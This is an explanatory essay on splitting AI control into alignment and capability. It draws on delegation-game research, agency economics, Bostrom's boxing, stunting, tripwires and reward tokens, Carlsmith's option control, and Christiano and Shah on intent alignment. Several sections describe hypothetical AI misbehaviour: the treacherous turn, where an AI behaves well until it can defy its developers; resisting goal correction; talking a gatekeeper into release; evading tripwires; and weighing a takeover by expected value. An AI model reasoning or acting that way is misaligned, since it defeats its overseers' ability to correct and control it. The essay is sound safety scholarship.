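# Control of an AI agent as alignment and capability: the two-part decomposition and its history

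## What it means for a principal to control an agent

When a person gives a task to an AI system, the system may not do what the person would want. In terms from economics, the person is the principal and the system is the agent. Control, in one sense, is the degree to which the agent acts in line with the principal's preferences. Researchers often split it into two parts, how similar the agent's preferences are to the principal's and how capable the agent is of pursuing its own.

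A passenger in a self-driving car wants to travel along the coast, but the car takes the motorway. Its software may rank routes by speed and comfort, and the motorway is better on both. Or it may rank the coast road first, as the passenger does, but make a mistake in working out the route. A better route planner would fix the second problem but not the first, which requires a different objective.

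The example is slightly adapted from *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), which studies what happens when several people each delegate to a machine and the machines then interact. In the original, one car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the beachfront, which the paper classes as an alignment problem. Another wrongly takes the beachfront because it cannot calculate the best route, which is a capabilities problem. Alignment is thus the part of control that concerns preferences. Capability is how well an agent achieves its own objectives, so a car that is very good at finding the motorway is highly capable even if its passenger hates motorways.

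### Preferences, policies and regret

A car "prefers" the motorway in the sense that its utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, gives the motorway a higher number than the beachfront. The word doesn't imply that the car has feelings. In the example, each car gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The table lists the four possible outcomes for a car with their utilities, followed by two ways of changing the numbers.

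| Outcome for the car | Utility | Times 10, plus 7 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear | 6 | 67 | 36 |
| Motorway, congested | 3 | 37 | 9 |
| Beachfront, clear | 2 | 27 | 4 |
| Beachfront, congested | 0 | 7 | 0 |

All three columns rank the outcomes in the same order, but the squared column expresses different preferences over gambles. With the original numbers, an even chance of a clear motorway or a congested beachfront is worth 3 on average, the same as a congested motorway for certain. Multiplying by ten and adding seven makes both options worth 37, so they remain tied. Squaring breaks the tie, because the gamble is then worth 18 and the congested motorway 9. Two utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles if and only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other, meaning that it can be obtained by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.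 Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither the rescaling nor the shift changes which behaviour is optimal.

The raw numbers are therefore not enough to tell whether a passenger and the car agree. A passenger with utilities of 60, 30, 20 and 0 for the four outcomes has exactly the car's preferences, even though the numbers are very different. A passenger who gives the clear motorway 3 and the clear beachfront 5 has numbers much closer to the car's 6 and 2, but wants the opposite road. Any sensible measure of alignment has to put the two utility functions on a common scale before comparing them, as Sourbut and colleagues do.

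Preferences alone do not move a car. What it does depends on its policy, a rule that fixes an action for each situation the agent might find itself in. Policies are what an observer can hope to see, at least in principle, whereas the preferences behind them are a matter of inference. A policy also gives the principal something to evaluate, and the usual yardstick is regret:

regret = expected value of the best available policy − expected value of the policy the agent follows

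For questions of control, regret is measured by the principal's values. Only expected regret counts, so bad luck is excluded. A car that picks the right road on the evidence and then meets an unforeseeable accident has caused no regret in this sense.

Suppose the passenger's utilities are again 3 for the motorway and 5 for the coast, and ignore the other car. If the car takes the motorway, the passenger's regret is 2, whether the car had the wrong objective or botched the route. To tell these cases apart, we have to compute regret again using the car's own utilities. A car that prefers the motorway has no regret, because it took that route. A car that shares the passenger's preferences but took the motorway by mistake has a regret of 2. A car that prefers the motorway could also miscalculate and end up on the coast road. The passenger would then have no regret even though both parts of control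 had failed, so a single good outcome is weak evidence that an agent is under control.

Principals can lose out even when each has perfect control of its own agent. Suppose both passengers share their cars' preferences. Each car does best by taking the motorway whatever the other does (3 beats 2 if the other car is there, and 6 beats 0 if it is not), so both take it and each gets 3. If they had split up, one would have got 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of cooperation, and they prove that in some games such failures alone can lose principals almost everything at stake. In their model, every principal has one agent, leaves the decision entirely to it and takes no action itself.

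### One sentence and four precedents

Sourbut and colleagues write that control "can be decomposed" into the questions of "how similar the agent's preferences are to the principal's" and "how capable the agent is of pursuing its preferences". They say others have noted this before, and cite four works.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a very powerful AI into those that limit what it can do and those that shape what it wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano separated motive from competence in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where he called an assistant "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants, regardless of how well it succeeds. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished having an acceptable objective from pursuing an objective robustly, including under conditions unlike those of training. Armstrong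 and Mindermann split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases and mistakes included.

These are four different distinctions. Bostrom distinguishes between measures a developer might take, and treats capability as something to limit because a powerful AI with the wrong goals is dangerous. Sourbut and colleagues treat a lack of capability as one way for control to fail. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the AI is the observer, and it tries to decompose the policy of a human, who would normally be the principal. Even the versions that sound most alike can classify the same case differently. A car that takes the motorway because it falsely believes its passenger loves motorways is aligned by Christiano's definition, but a direct comparison of their preferences would show that the car and passenger rank the two roads in opposite order.

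The citations show only that several people have found it useful to separate what an agent is trying to do from how well it does it. They do not show that these people agree on where to draw the distinction.

Decomposing control into questions about alignment and capability identifies two places where control can fail. Sourbut and colleagues later give alignment and capability a score each, between 0 and 1, but their sentence about decomposing control contains no rule for combining the scores. Choosing a product, a sum or some other rule requires a separate argument.

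The paper adds the view that alignment is a feature of the game and capability is a feature of how the agents play it. In the car example, the utilities of the car and its passenger determine how far the two agree before any driving takes place. Capability shows only in how close the car comes, when driving, to its own best result given what the other car does.

### What economists know about delegation

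Economists studied principals and agents for decades before anyone applied the terms to AI. TheoryHub's *Agency Theory* traces the theory to largely independent work in the early 1970s by Stephen Ross, who treated agency as a problem of designing incentives under imperfect information, and Barry Mitnick, who approached it through the study of institutions. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. It adds that if both try to maximise their own utility, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests.

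In a summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher illustrates the difficulty with a house purchase. A buyer with no time to view houses hires an agent to do it. The agent wants the fee and won't live in the house, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent viewed or how hard the agent bargained.

A principal has trouble controlling an agent when their interests conflict and the principal can't fully observe the agent's actions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences identifies these two conditions in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory. Both are necessary, because the principal wouldn't need to watch an agent who shared its interests, and could simply pay for the right actions if it could see them all. When interests differ and actions are hidden, the principal has to rely on incentives tied to something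 it can observe.

It is hard to choose what to base an agent's pay on. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 that the best contract links pay to every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. A manager's pay should therefore depend on how the firm's shares perform relative to those of similar firms, since pay based on the share price alone also rewards good luck. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may neglect creativity and independent thinking, so a fixed salary can work better than a strong incentive that covers only part of the job.

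Incentives also add to the price of the work. Suppose a thorough search takes effort that the house-hunter values at 10 and raises the chance of finding a good house from 40% to 80%. A buyer who could watch the search would need to pay only 10 for it. If the buyer sees only the house, they have to offer a bonus for a good one. When the agent owes nothing for a bad house, the bonus *b* must be large enough that 0.8*b* − 10 is at least 0.4*b*, which makes the smallest workable bonus 25. The buyer then pays 20 on average for effort worth 10. The extra 10 is an agency rent, a payment the agent collects because the principal cannot see the agent's effort. If thoroughness raised the chance only to 60%, a good house would be weaker evidence of effort, the bonus would have to be 50, and the rent would double to 20.

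In *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, Biais and Landier (2013) start from this link between the size of the incentive problem and the size of the rent. They then let agents choose how opaque their methods are, so an agent may profit from working in ways the principal cannot follow.

Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and a residual loss, which is the monetary value of the harm the principal still suffers when the agent departs from the principal's interests. The residual loss is the closest concept in this literature to regret, but it counts only what is left after both sides have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile.

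This analysis only partly carries over to AI. Jensen and Meckling assume that everyone maximises, so their agent never miscalculates. In terms of the two-part decomposition, capability is fixed at its maximum and only alignment varies, so their model has no counterpart to the second car, which cannot work out the route. Pay also works indirectly, by making it worthwhile for an agent to act as if they cared about the principal's goals, whereas an AI developer can at least try to build those goals in. The measurement problem remains, however, because speed and comfort are easy to put into a car's objective function and a passenger's liking for the sea is not. A car that optimises only speed and comfort is in much the same position as the teacher paid by test scores.

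### Three uses of the word "control"

Bostrom applied the economists' framework and found two agency problems in building a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. In the first, a project's sponsors need its engineers to act in the sponsors' interests. This is an ordinary agency problem between humans. In the second, the developers need the AI itself to pursue the goals they intend. IEET's summary uses the name "control problem" only for the second, while the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* uses it for both. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes Bostrom's own definition as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do".

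Bostrom uses the word "control" differently from Sourbut and colleagues, who treat it as a matter of degree that applies to any agent, including a navigation system. His control problem concerns a kind of machine that did not exist when he wrote, and human survival may depend on solving it. The two uses can differ in practice. If engineers sealed a hostile AI in a box from which it could do no harm, they would have made some progress on Bostrom's problem, at least for a while, but they would not have produced an agent whose preferences resembled theirs.

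Christiano at first described his work as part of "the AI control problem", following Bostrom, but dropped the phrase after other people objected to it. He came to describe the control problem as coping with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to this problem, which is to avoid the difference in the first place, so it does not include secure boxes.

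In the third, more recent use, "AI control" is the name for research on how to get useful work out of AI systems while preventing serious harm, even assuming the systems are untrustworthy.

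## Limiting what an AI can do and choosing what it wants

*Superintelligence* (2014) describes two agency problems in a project to build a superintelligence. The first is between the sponsor and the engineers it hires, who may be disloyal. Bostrom expected standard management techniques to apply to this problem, such as background checks, good version control for the software and oversight by several independent monitors. These safeguards cost money and slow the work, so a project that is short of funds or racing a rival may skimp on them. The second problem is between the project and the AI itself, and he thought it would require new techniques.

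Developers can learn little about an AI system's goals from its good record in a secure environment. People usually gain confidence in a technology by trying it in the laboratory, then on a small scale, and stopping if anything goes wrong. This is less informative for an AI system that can plan, because the system may have goals its developers would reject and may understand that they would alter it or shut it down if they knew. It would then have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need their approval, so a hostile but patient system and a well-meaning one would build up the same record. Bostrom calls the moment when the hostile system stops cooperating the treacherous turn. Developers also have to get the goals right in advance, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from changing them.

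Better information would not be enough to control an AI either. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that aligning an AI's values with people's has the same structure as a principal–agent problem, which is mainly a problem of one side knowing more than the other. But a fully informed principal still needs some way to enforce the contract. Bostrom points out that legal and economic sanctions cannot restrain an agent with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Learning what such an agent intends helps only if people can still act on it.

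### Limiting what the system can do

Bostrom divides methods of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. He describes four methods of each kind.

Boxing lets the system affect the world only through approved channels. Physical boxing takes away robotic arms and similar equipment. It also puts a metal mesh around the computer to block radio waves, which even a system with no equipment might generate by moving electrons around its own circuits. A designer could easily miss this, and Bostrom wonders how many similar holes there are. Informational boxing restricts what comes out, for instance by cutting the internet connection. Someone still has to read the answers, and a superintelligent persuader may talk that person into letting it out. Developers could narrow the channel to typed text, or to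 a yes or no. If they close it altogether, the system is useless, and it may still influence anyone who examines it, for example by breaking down in whatever way makes the engineers most likely to restart it.

In practice, developers have been unwilling to give up so much usefulness. Kolt (2026) describes AI agents that companies have built to navigate the internet independently and carry out a wide range of tasks, which is close to the opposite of confining an AI to a box.

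Incentive methods leave the system free to act but arrange its surroundings so that good behaviour serves its goals. One such method relies on penalties imposed by society. A charitable foundation, for example, has reason to obey the law whatever its goals, because it could otherwise be fined or closed. This works only while others are strong enough to impose the penalties. A balance of power among several AIs might keep any one of them from taking over the world, but each could still use its share of influence for something worthless to its principal, such as making paperclips.

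In another version, the developers hand out the rewards. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to collect "cryptographic reward tokens", secret strings of numbers that its operators can quickly destroy. The first token provides 99% of all the utility the AI could ever have, the next provides 99% of what remains, and so on. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and losing a token means losing all later ones, an AI that rebels can expect at most 98% of the available utility. If cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, an AI that cooperates can expect more than 99% of 99%, or 98.01%, from the next token alone. Cooperating is therefore slightly better, and it remains so after every token because the remaining utility is always divided in the same proportions.

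The scheme fails if the AI doubts that the operators will keep giving it tokens. They might change their minds, raise the standard or fall ill, and the AI may decide that relying on them is riskier than seizing the tokens. The operators must also be able to tell whether the AI's work serves their interests. Danaher, writing for IEET, found the category confusing because it seemed to overlap with motivation selection. The token scheme does overlap with it, since the AI pursues tokens only because its developers gave it that final goal, and Bostrom presents the scheme as a combination of the two approaches.

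A stranger incentive depends just as much on what the AI wants. An AI might suspect that it lives in a computer simulation and cooperate in case the simulator rewards good behaviour. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it will probably ignore the suspicion, because it can make far more of them if its world is real. But a simulator could fully satisfy an AI that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips, so that AI may act on the suspicion.

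Stunting limits the system's own abilities by giving it slow hardware, little memory or narrow data. An AI that is stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one that is stunted too much is, in Bostrom's words, "just another piece of dumb software", and some other project can still build a dangerous AI. Narrow data may also restrict the AI less than it seems to. A superintelligence might use a database about peptide chemistry to infer the state of human science, how the measuring instruments were made and something about the societies that built them.

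Tripwires are tests that shut the system down at signs of danger. Developers might install a fake internet port that a properly designed AI would have no reason to use, or watch for a skill that improves faster than expected. They might also monitor how the AI represents its final goals. Bostrom thought tripwires were important during development, but he doubted that they would contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any trap people could devise. Even a good tripwire also depends on how staff respond, because it gives no protection if impatient managers simply switch the system back on.

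### Choosing what it wants

Motivation selection aims to build a system that would not use its power harmfully even if it were free to. The most straightforward method, direct specification, is to write down the rules or goals. Bostrom tests this method on Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must neither injure people nor let them come to harm. If the law means minimising the probability of harm, no other rule ever applies, because some action always has a tiny effect on that probability. The law also gives no way to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. Human laws have similar gaps, but judges fill them with common sense and legislators can revise the laws.

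Replacing the rules with a goal does not remove the difficulty. An AI with the goal of maximising the balance of pleasure over pain might fill the universe with the computations that meet its definition of pleasure using the fewest resources. If the definition were slightly wrong, the universe might then contain no one who feels anything.

Domesticity means giving the AI modest aims, so that developers need to define good conduct only in a narrow setting. They might build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Even an oracle would be unsafe if its only goal were the obvious one, accuracy, because it would have a reason to make sure people asked it easy questions. The developers might add the goal of having little effect on the world beyond the effect of honest answers. They would then need a measure of impact that agreed with human judgements about which effects are large.

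Developers could box an oracle and also try to give it goals that left it with no wish to escape. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published two years before *Superintelligence*, discusses oracles, and its subtitle refers to both "controlling" and "using" one. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, one of the book's points is that an oracle might still be useful if its goals are not aligned with its user's. For example, a mathematical proof can be valuable to someone who distrusts its source, provided they can check it.

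In indirect normativity, developers specify a procedure for finding the AI's goal instead of the goal itself. For example, they might direct the AI to work out what people would have wished it to do if they had thought long and hard about it. Bostrom considered this approach very important because it would let the superintelligence do much of the difficult thinking. The developers would still have to choose the procedure, including whose wishes count and how to idealise them, and they could choose wrongly.

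Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human's, and makes it more intelligent. This is impossible with an AI built from scratch. Bostrom also feared that making a human more intelligent might alter their motives, which evolved untidily and which nobody understands well.

### The orthogonality thesis

Treating ability and motive as separate targets makes sense only if one does not determine the other. Bostrom defends this assumption with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where every point represents a logically possible agent. One such agent is a highly intelligent AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

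The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motives, and a system that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it remains an empirical question how far ability and motive vary separately in the systems people build. Bostrom expected crude goals to be easier to install, since a programmer can measure how many digits of pi a machine has calculated far more easily than how well humans are flourishing. This prediction about engineering could be wrong without affecting the thesis.

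The main philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would not keep a worthless goal. It would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people to make paperclips is wrong, and a rational being acts on the reasons it sees. Bostrom replies that his thesis concerns intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser might not be fully rational in some richer sense, but it could still be extremely good at getting paperclips, and that skill determines how much it can change the world. He adds that the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory of motivation, the view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire.

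This answers someone who objects only to calling the sand-counter "rational". It is less decisive against someone who thinks that great enough reasoning ability must bring insight into what is worth doing, and that anyone with this insight would be motivated by it. On that view, a brilliant sand-counter is impossible. For the view to be true, there would have to be facts about value that any good reasoner discovers, and every possible machine that discovered them would have to care about them, including one built to choose its actions by their effect on a count of sand. The second requirement is hard to believe, because people often know what they ought to do and do something else.

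Even if ability and motive are logically separate, one can affect the other over time. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. An agent will usually also try to keep its present final goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if its goals changed. As an agent becomes more capable, it can better resist attempts to correct its motives.

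### Capability as a threat and as an asset

A more capable AI could do more damage while its motives are in doubt, but once its motives are safe, the same ability helps the principal. Bostrom reasons that a superintelligence is good at achieving its ends, so one that prefers not to cause harm will tend not to cause it.

The same holds for a self-driving car. If the passenger wants the coast road and the car prefers the motorway, the passenger may be better off with a poor route planner, which will sometimes take the coast road by mistake. If they both prefer the coast road, every improvement in the planner helps. A formula for control therefore has to allow for the fact that capability can hurt the principal when goals conflict and help when they agree.

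Later versions of the decomposition can obscure the fact that low capability sometimes helps the principal. Sourbut and colleagues count low capability as a failure of control, which suits a principal who has a well-disposed agent and wants a task done. But a principal with a hostile agent has reason to prefer that it be less capable. Stunting an AI is a dilemma because its developers both need its ability and fear it.

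Some economists doubt that more capable agents are so dangerous. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson criticises Christiano's fear that increasingly capable AIs would collect agency rents large enough to leave people catastrophically worse off. Hanson knows of no support for this in the large literature on agency problems, which attributes them to factors such as hidden actions and noisy information about outcomes. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* replies that Christiano's argument needs only rents of the usual size, because the main loss would come later, outside the principal–agent relationship. People would probably be richer in absolute terms, but their share of influence over the future, which they also care about, could shrink.

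Hanson's criticism is a serious objection to the claim that delegation itself becomes disastrous as agents improve. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, who worries about an agent powerful enough to ignore its contract, because studies of managers and employees, who work under laws they can't overthrow, are weak evidence about such an agent.

### From capabilities to options

"Capability control" is a poor name for much of what Bostrom puts under it. Stunting makes an AI less skilled, but boxing need not, since a boxed AI may be as clever as a free one. Rewarding an AI for cooperating does not reduce its abilities either. Boxing and rewards change what the AI can achieve by acting in different ways.

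The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) divides the task of preventing rogue behaviour into motivation control and option control. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith uses "control" to cover both parts. An AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment. A hacker with the skills to break into a bank's network does not have that option while locked in a room without a computer. For an AI, the environment includes the security of the laboratory that runs it and the state of the wider world, such as how well countries could coordinate a response if it escaped.

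Carlsmith compares the best rogue option open to an AI, such as an attempt to seize power, with its best non-rogue option. The AI goes rogue if the rogue option is better by its own values. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 30. With an even chance of success, an attempt is worth 50, which is more than cooperation is worth, so the AI attempts a takeover.

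Option control changes the AI's options without changing its values. Better security might cut the chance of success to 20%, which would reduce the attempt's value to 20. The developers could instead offer the AI something it already wants, so that cooperation is worth more than 50 to it. Motivation control changes how the AI values the same options. If the AI disliked the lying and hacking involved enough to lower the value of any attempt by 25, an attempt with the original 50% chance of success would be worth only 25, and the AI would cooperate.

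Neither result is permanent. If the AI became more skilled and its chance of success rose to 60%, an attempt would be worth 35 even after the deduction, and the AI would go rogue. It would need an aversion worth more than 70 to refuse a takeover that was certain to succeed. Motivation control in Carlsmith's sense has to work in situations like this, where the AI could successfully go rogue and must choose not to.

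The distinction also resolves much of Danaher's puzzle about incentives. Offering an AI a reward for cooperation is option control if it changes what the AI can get without changing its values, whereas designing an AI to crave reward tokens is motivation control. Carlsmith is more hopeful about rewards when the AI's wants are short-term or easily satisfied, and expects rewards to make little difference to an AI that already dominates humanity.

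Limiting capability cannot solve the whole problem, because a superintelligence is by definition vastly better than people at cognitive tasks. Its environment could in principle still restrain it, but it might use strategies that no human could anticipate or recognise in progress. Carlsmith therefore expects that blocking those strategies would take superhuman help from a source people could safely use, perhaps weaker or more specialised AIs working with humans. He considers option control most promising for earlier systems, which can do very useful work but cannot yet overpower humanity. He thinks people will probably also need a mature science of motivation control by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence.

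Testing what an AI wants runs into a version of the treacherous turn. Developers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see whether it would refuse. They have to test it where it can do no great harm and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where it could. Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless, since people can be quite sure that a close friend would not kill them given the chance, even if the friend has never had one.

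Testing an AI's motives safely becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable. An AI skilled enough at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one skilled enough at hacking may be dangerous to run behind ordinary computer security. Carlsmith notes that the range of safe tests shrinks unless option control keeps pace. Developers therefore need some control over an AI's options before they can learn about its motives.

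## Alignment as trying to do what the principal wants

Bostrom's control problem covers any way of keeping a superintelligence from doing harm, including confining it. Christiano picked out a smaller problem, building an AI that tries to help. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* he calls an AI aligned with its operator H, the principal, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. If developers built an AI that tried as hard to do what its principal wants, he would say they had solved the alignment problem.

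An assistant that is trying to do what its principal wants can still do the job badly. It may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what the principal wants at that moment. If asked to tidy a study, it may throw out an old envelope because it doesn't know there is a cheque inside, or throw out handwritten drafts because it doesn't know the principal wanted to keep them. The first is a mistake about the world and the second is a mistake about the principal's preferences. Christiano allows for both. He adds that an aligned AI might try to build another aligned AI and produce an unaligned one.

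More knowledge or skill would make all these mistakes rarer. The assistant would then be better but, in Christiano's sense, no more aligned, because alignment describes only its motives. He also separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from that of finding out what the right thing is. An aligned AI would work on the second problem too, but it might fail, as a person might.

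### Apples and oranges

Christiano's main example is an assistant who thinks the principal likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, when the principal really prefers oranges. Whether the assistant is trying to do what the principal wants depends on which of two readings is used, which philosophers call *de dicto* (about what is said) and *de re* (about the thing). On the de dicto reading, the assistant is trying to do what the principal wants, because it aims to do whatever that turns out to be. On the de re reading, it is not, because the principal wants oranges and the assistant is trying to get apples. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he counts buying the apples as aligned behaviour.

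The readings can also differ in the other direction. An assistant might buy oranges only because the grocer pays a commission on them. The principal then gets the right fruit, even though the assistant wasn't trying to please them. The table lists four assistants, all working for a principal who prefers oranges.

| What the assistant does | Aligned de dicto? | Aligned de re? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys oranges, knowing the principal prefers them and wanting to please | Yes | Yes |
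| Buys apples, wrongly thinking the principal prefers them | Yes | No |
| Buys oranges for the commission | No | Yes |
| Buys apples for the commission | No | No |

The mistaken assistant and the assistant on commission both buy apples, but they respond differently when told that the principal prefers oranges. The mistaken assistant switches to oranges, while the one on commission keeps buying apples. Information about the principal's tastes, like information about where the shop is, helps only an assistant who already wants to please the principal. That is a good reason to count it as part of capability.

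An AI could therefore be fully aligned in Christiano's sense while knowing almost nothing about what its principal wants. Sourbut and colleagues compare the preferences of principal and agent directly, so they separate alignment from capability differently. Christiano accepts that a broader definition, or the de re reading, would also be defensible. He likes it less because it includes many more problems, which he thought were less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

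An aligned assistant will also try to do what the principal wants when deciding whether to ask. Christiano lists what it should consider: how much the choice matters, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Suppose getting the wrong fruit is as bad for the principal as taking five phone calls. If the assistant is 70% sure about the apples, guessing is as bad on average as 1.5 calls, so it should call. If it is 90% sure, guessing is only as bad as half a call, so it should guess. The assistant can get this wrong too, for instance by misjudging when it may interrupt and never asking.

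The same reasoning applies to much worse mistakes than buying the wrong fruit. Before Christiano wrote the post, he discussed the definition with the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai described an AI that generally infers its user's wishes well but misses the user's objection to "mindcrimes", wrongs done to conscious beings inside a computer simulation. Christiano replied that this AI makes a moral error but is still trying to do what its user wants, unlike an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, which hides the plot because it knows its user would object. He granted that an AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what its user wants, and thought that any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for this.

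He also did not count it as an alignment problem if an AI accepts a risk of extinction that its principal would, on reflection, find far too high, or if it wrongly gives in to a threat to blow up the world. His reason was that people will face decisions like these whether or not they build AI.

### What "trying" and "wants" leave open

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", and some agents are too weak for it to apply. If an assistant can't recognise its principal or communicate with them, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned with them. A program that reads handwritten digits is useful, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is trying to help. An agent therefore needs some capability before it can be aligned or misaligned, so the two parts of the decomposition are not completely independent, even in principle.

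It is also unclear how to tell what a more capable system is trying to do. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to say that the system is trying to achieve whatever objective its developers trained it on. He compares this to saying that people are motivated to maximise their reproductive fitness because evolution selected them for it.

He considers "what H wants" even more of a problem than "trying", and he makes clarifying it part of the alignment problem. This can be reconciled with the apples case, in which ignorance of what the principal wanted was no failure of alignment, by separating the meaning of "what the principal wants" from the facts about what a particular principal wants. The designers of a shopping app might define "what the customer wants" as whatever the customer clicks on. More data about clicks would not correct this, because the definition itself is wrong. An assistant who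 has the right idea of wanting but doesn't know about the oranges only needs more information.

Dai questioned Christiano about the same phrase. People can be wrong about their own values and may want an AI to do something harmful. Dai took the definition to imply that an AI that went along with this would be aligned. Christiano answered that by "want" he meant an idealised version of a person's wants, which is hard to define, rather than whatever the person has in mind at the moment. Dai agreed that this removed much of the disagreement, but warned that readers would keep misunderstanding the word, because it normally means what someone currently thinks they want.

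The word "alignment" also caused confusion. Christiano had once used "the alignment problem" for the task of building AI systems that share human values, including clarifying those values. In 2017 he dropped the term "control" and gave "alignment" its narrower meaning. He did so after an email discussion in which Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested "alignment" as a name for Bostrom's second principal–agent problem, the one between developers and their AI. Dai objected that MIRI had used "alignment" more broadly, for the whole task of making advanced AI turn out well, so readers told that a method might achieve "alignment" could expect far too much of it. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment".

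### Motivation and competence

In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah treated the definition as half of a plan for getting AI systems to do what people want. Developers would first build a system that is trying to do this, and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah called this the motivation–competence decomposition and contrasted it with an older plan, definition–optimization, in which developers define the behaviour they want and then work out how to get it.

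In the example of the passenger who wants to drive along the coast, the definition–optimization plan requires the car's developers to write an objective that gives sea views exactly the right weight against speed and comfort, and then build a planner that maximises it. On the motivation–competence plan, they try to build a car that wants to take passengers the way they would like to go. The car can ask the passenger, so nobody has to settle the weight of a sea view in advance. Shah counted this room for interaction in favour of motivation–competence, because interaction is awkward to fit into a plan that begins with a finished definition.

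His first reason for preferring it was that it puts the major, urgent difficulty into one part. A system that is trying to help will make mistakes, but he thought these much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He noted the exception on Christiano's list, a well-meaning AI that builds an unaligned successor. With definition–optimization, mistakes in either part are dangerous. The definition may leave out something important, and the optimiser may fail in conditions its developers did not foresee.

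Shah also expected small errors to do less damage. By Goodhart's law, a measure that normally tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises hard for the measure, so a slightly wrong definition can lead to a very bad outcome. Slightly wrong motives might be less harmful, because an AI that mostly wants to help would have some reason to let people correct its remaining faults, and might even help them do it. Shah was optimistic about this but said that it depended a lot on what "slightly worse" motives meant.

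People also provide examples of good motivation. Shah could easily imagine a person who was sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to work out the best possible behaviour for his goals or who could carry it out. Researchers had already spent a long time on the older plan of modelling AI systems as expected utility maximisers, and he thought they had found many negative results and few positive ones.

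In a later review of the post, Shah added an argument from assistance games. These are mathematical models in which an AI is uncertain about a person's reward function and interacts with that person to learn about it, because what it learns makes it more helpful. Shah hoped that an intent-aligned AI would seek information for the same reason, without the models' assumption that the person has a fixed reward function.

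Shah also listed drawbacks of the motivation–competence decomposition. It is informal, while definition–optimization can draw on the mathematics of expected utility. Few people had worked on motivation–competence when he wrote, so it was unclear whether progress was possible. Many researchers would also say that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a utility maximiser, in which case the old difficulties return however the problem is divided. Shah did not find that argument convincing.

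His case rests mainly on the claim that an AI with good motives is unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. He supports it with intuitions about helpful people, but such people rarely have the power to do great damage by accident. A much more powerful system could do more harm with the same kind of error, so the claim is more plausible for systems of modest power than for the superintelligence that worried Bostrom.

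### Urgent problems on the competence side

Dai thought Shah's explanation was very good but disagreed about which problems were urgent. The decomposition moves some crucial problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", which implies that they matter less. Dai named two of these problems, helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

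An AI with good intentions could still damage its users' values. It might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent pleasures they could not resist, like a much stronger version of an addictive video game. If they asked for its honest opinion, it might produce a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Under Christiano's definition, these are all mistakes by an aligned AI.

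Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to "implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research", and that he shouldn't have justified his definition by saying the other problems were less urgent. He kept it because he wanted to discuss and compare the problems separately, and people who disagree about the problems' relative importance need separate names for them.

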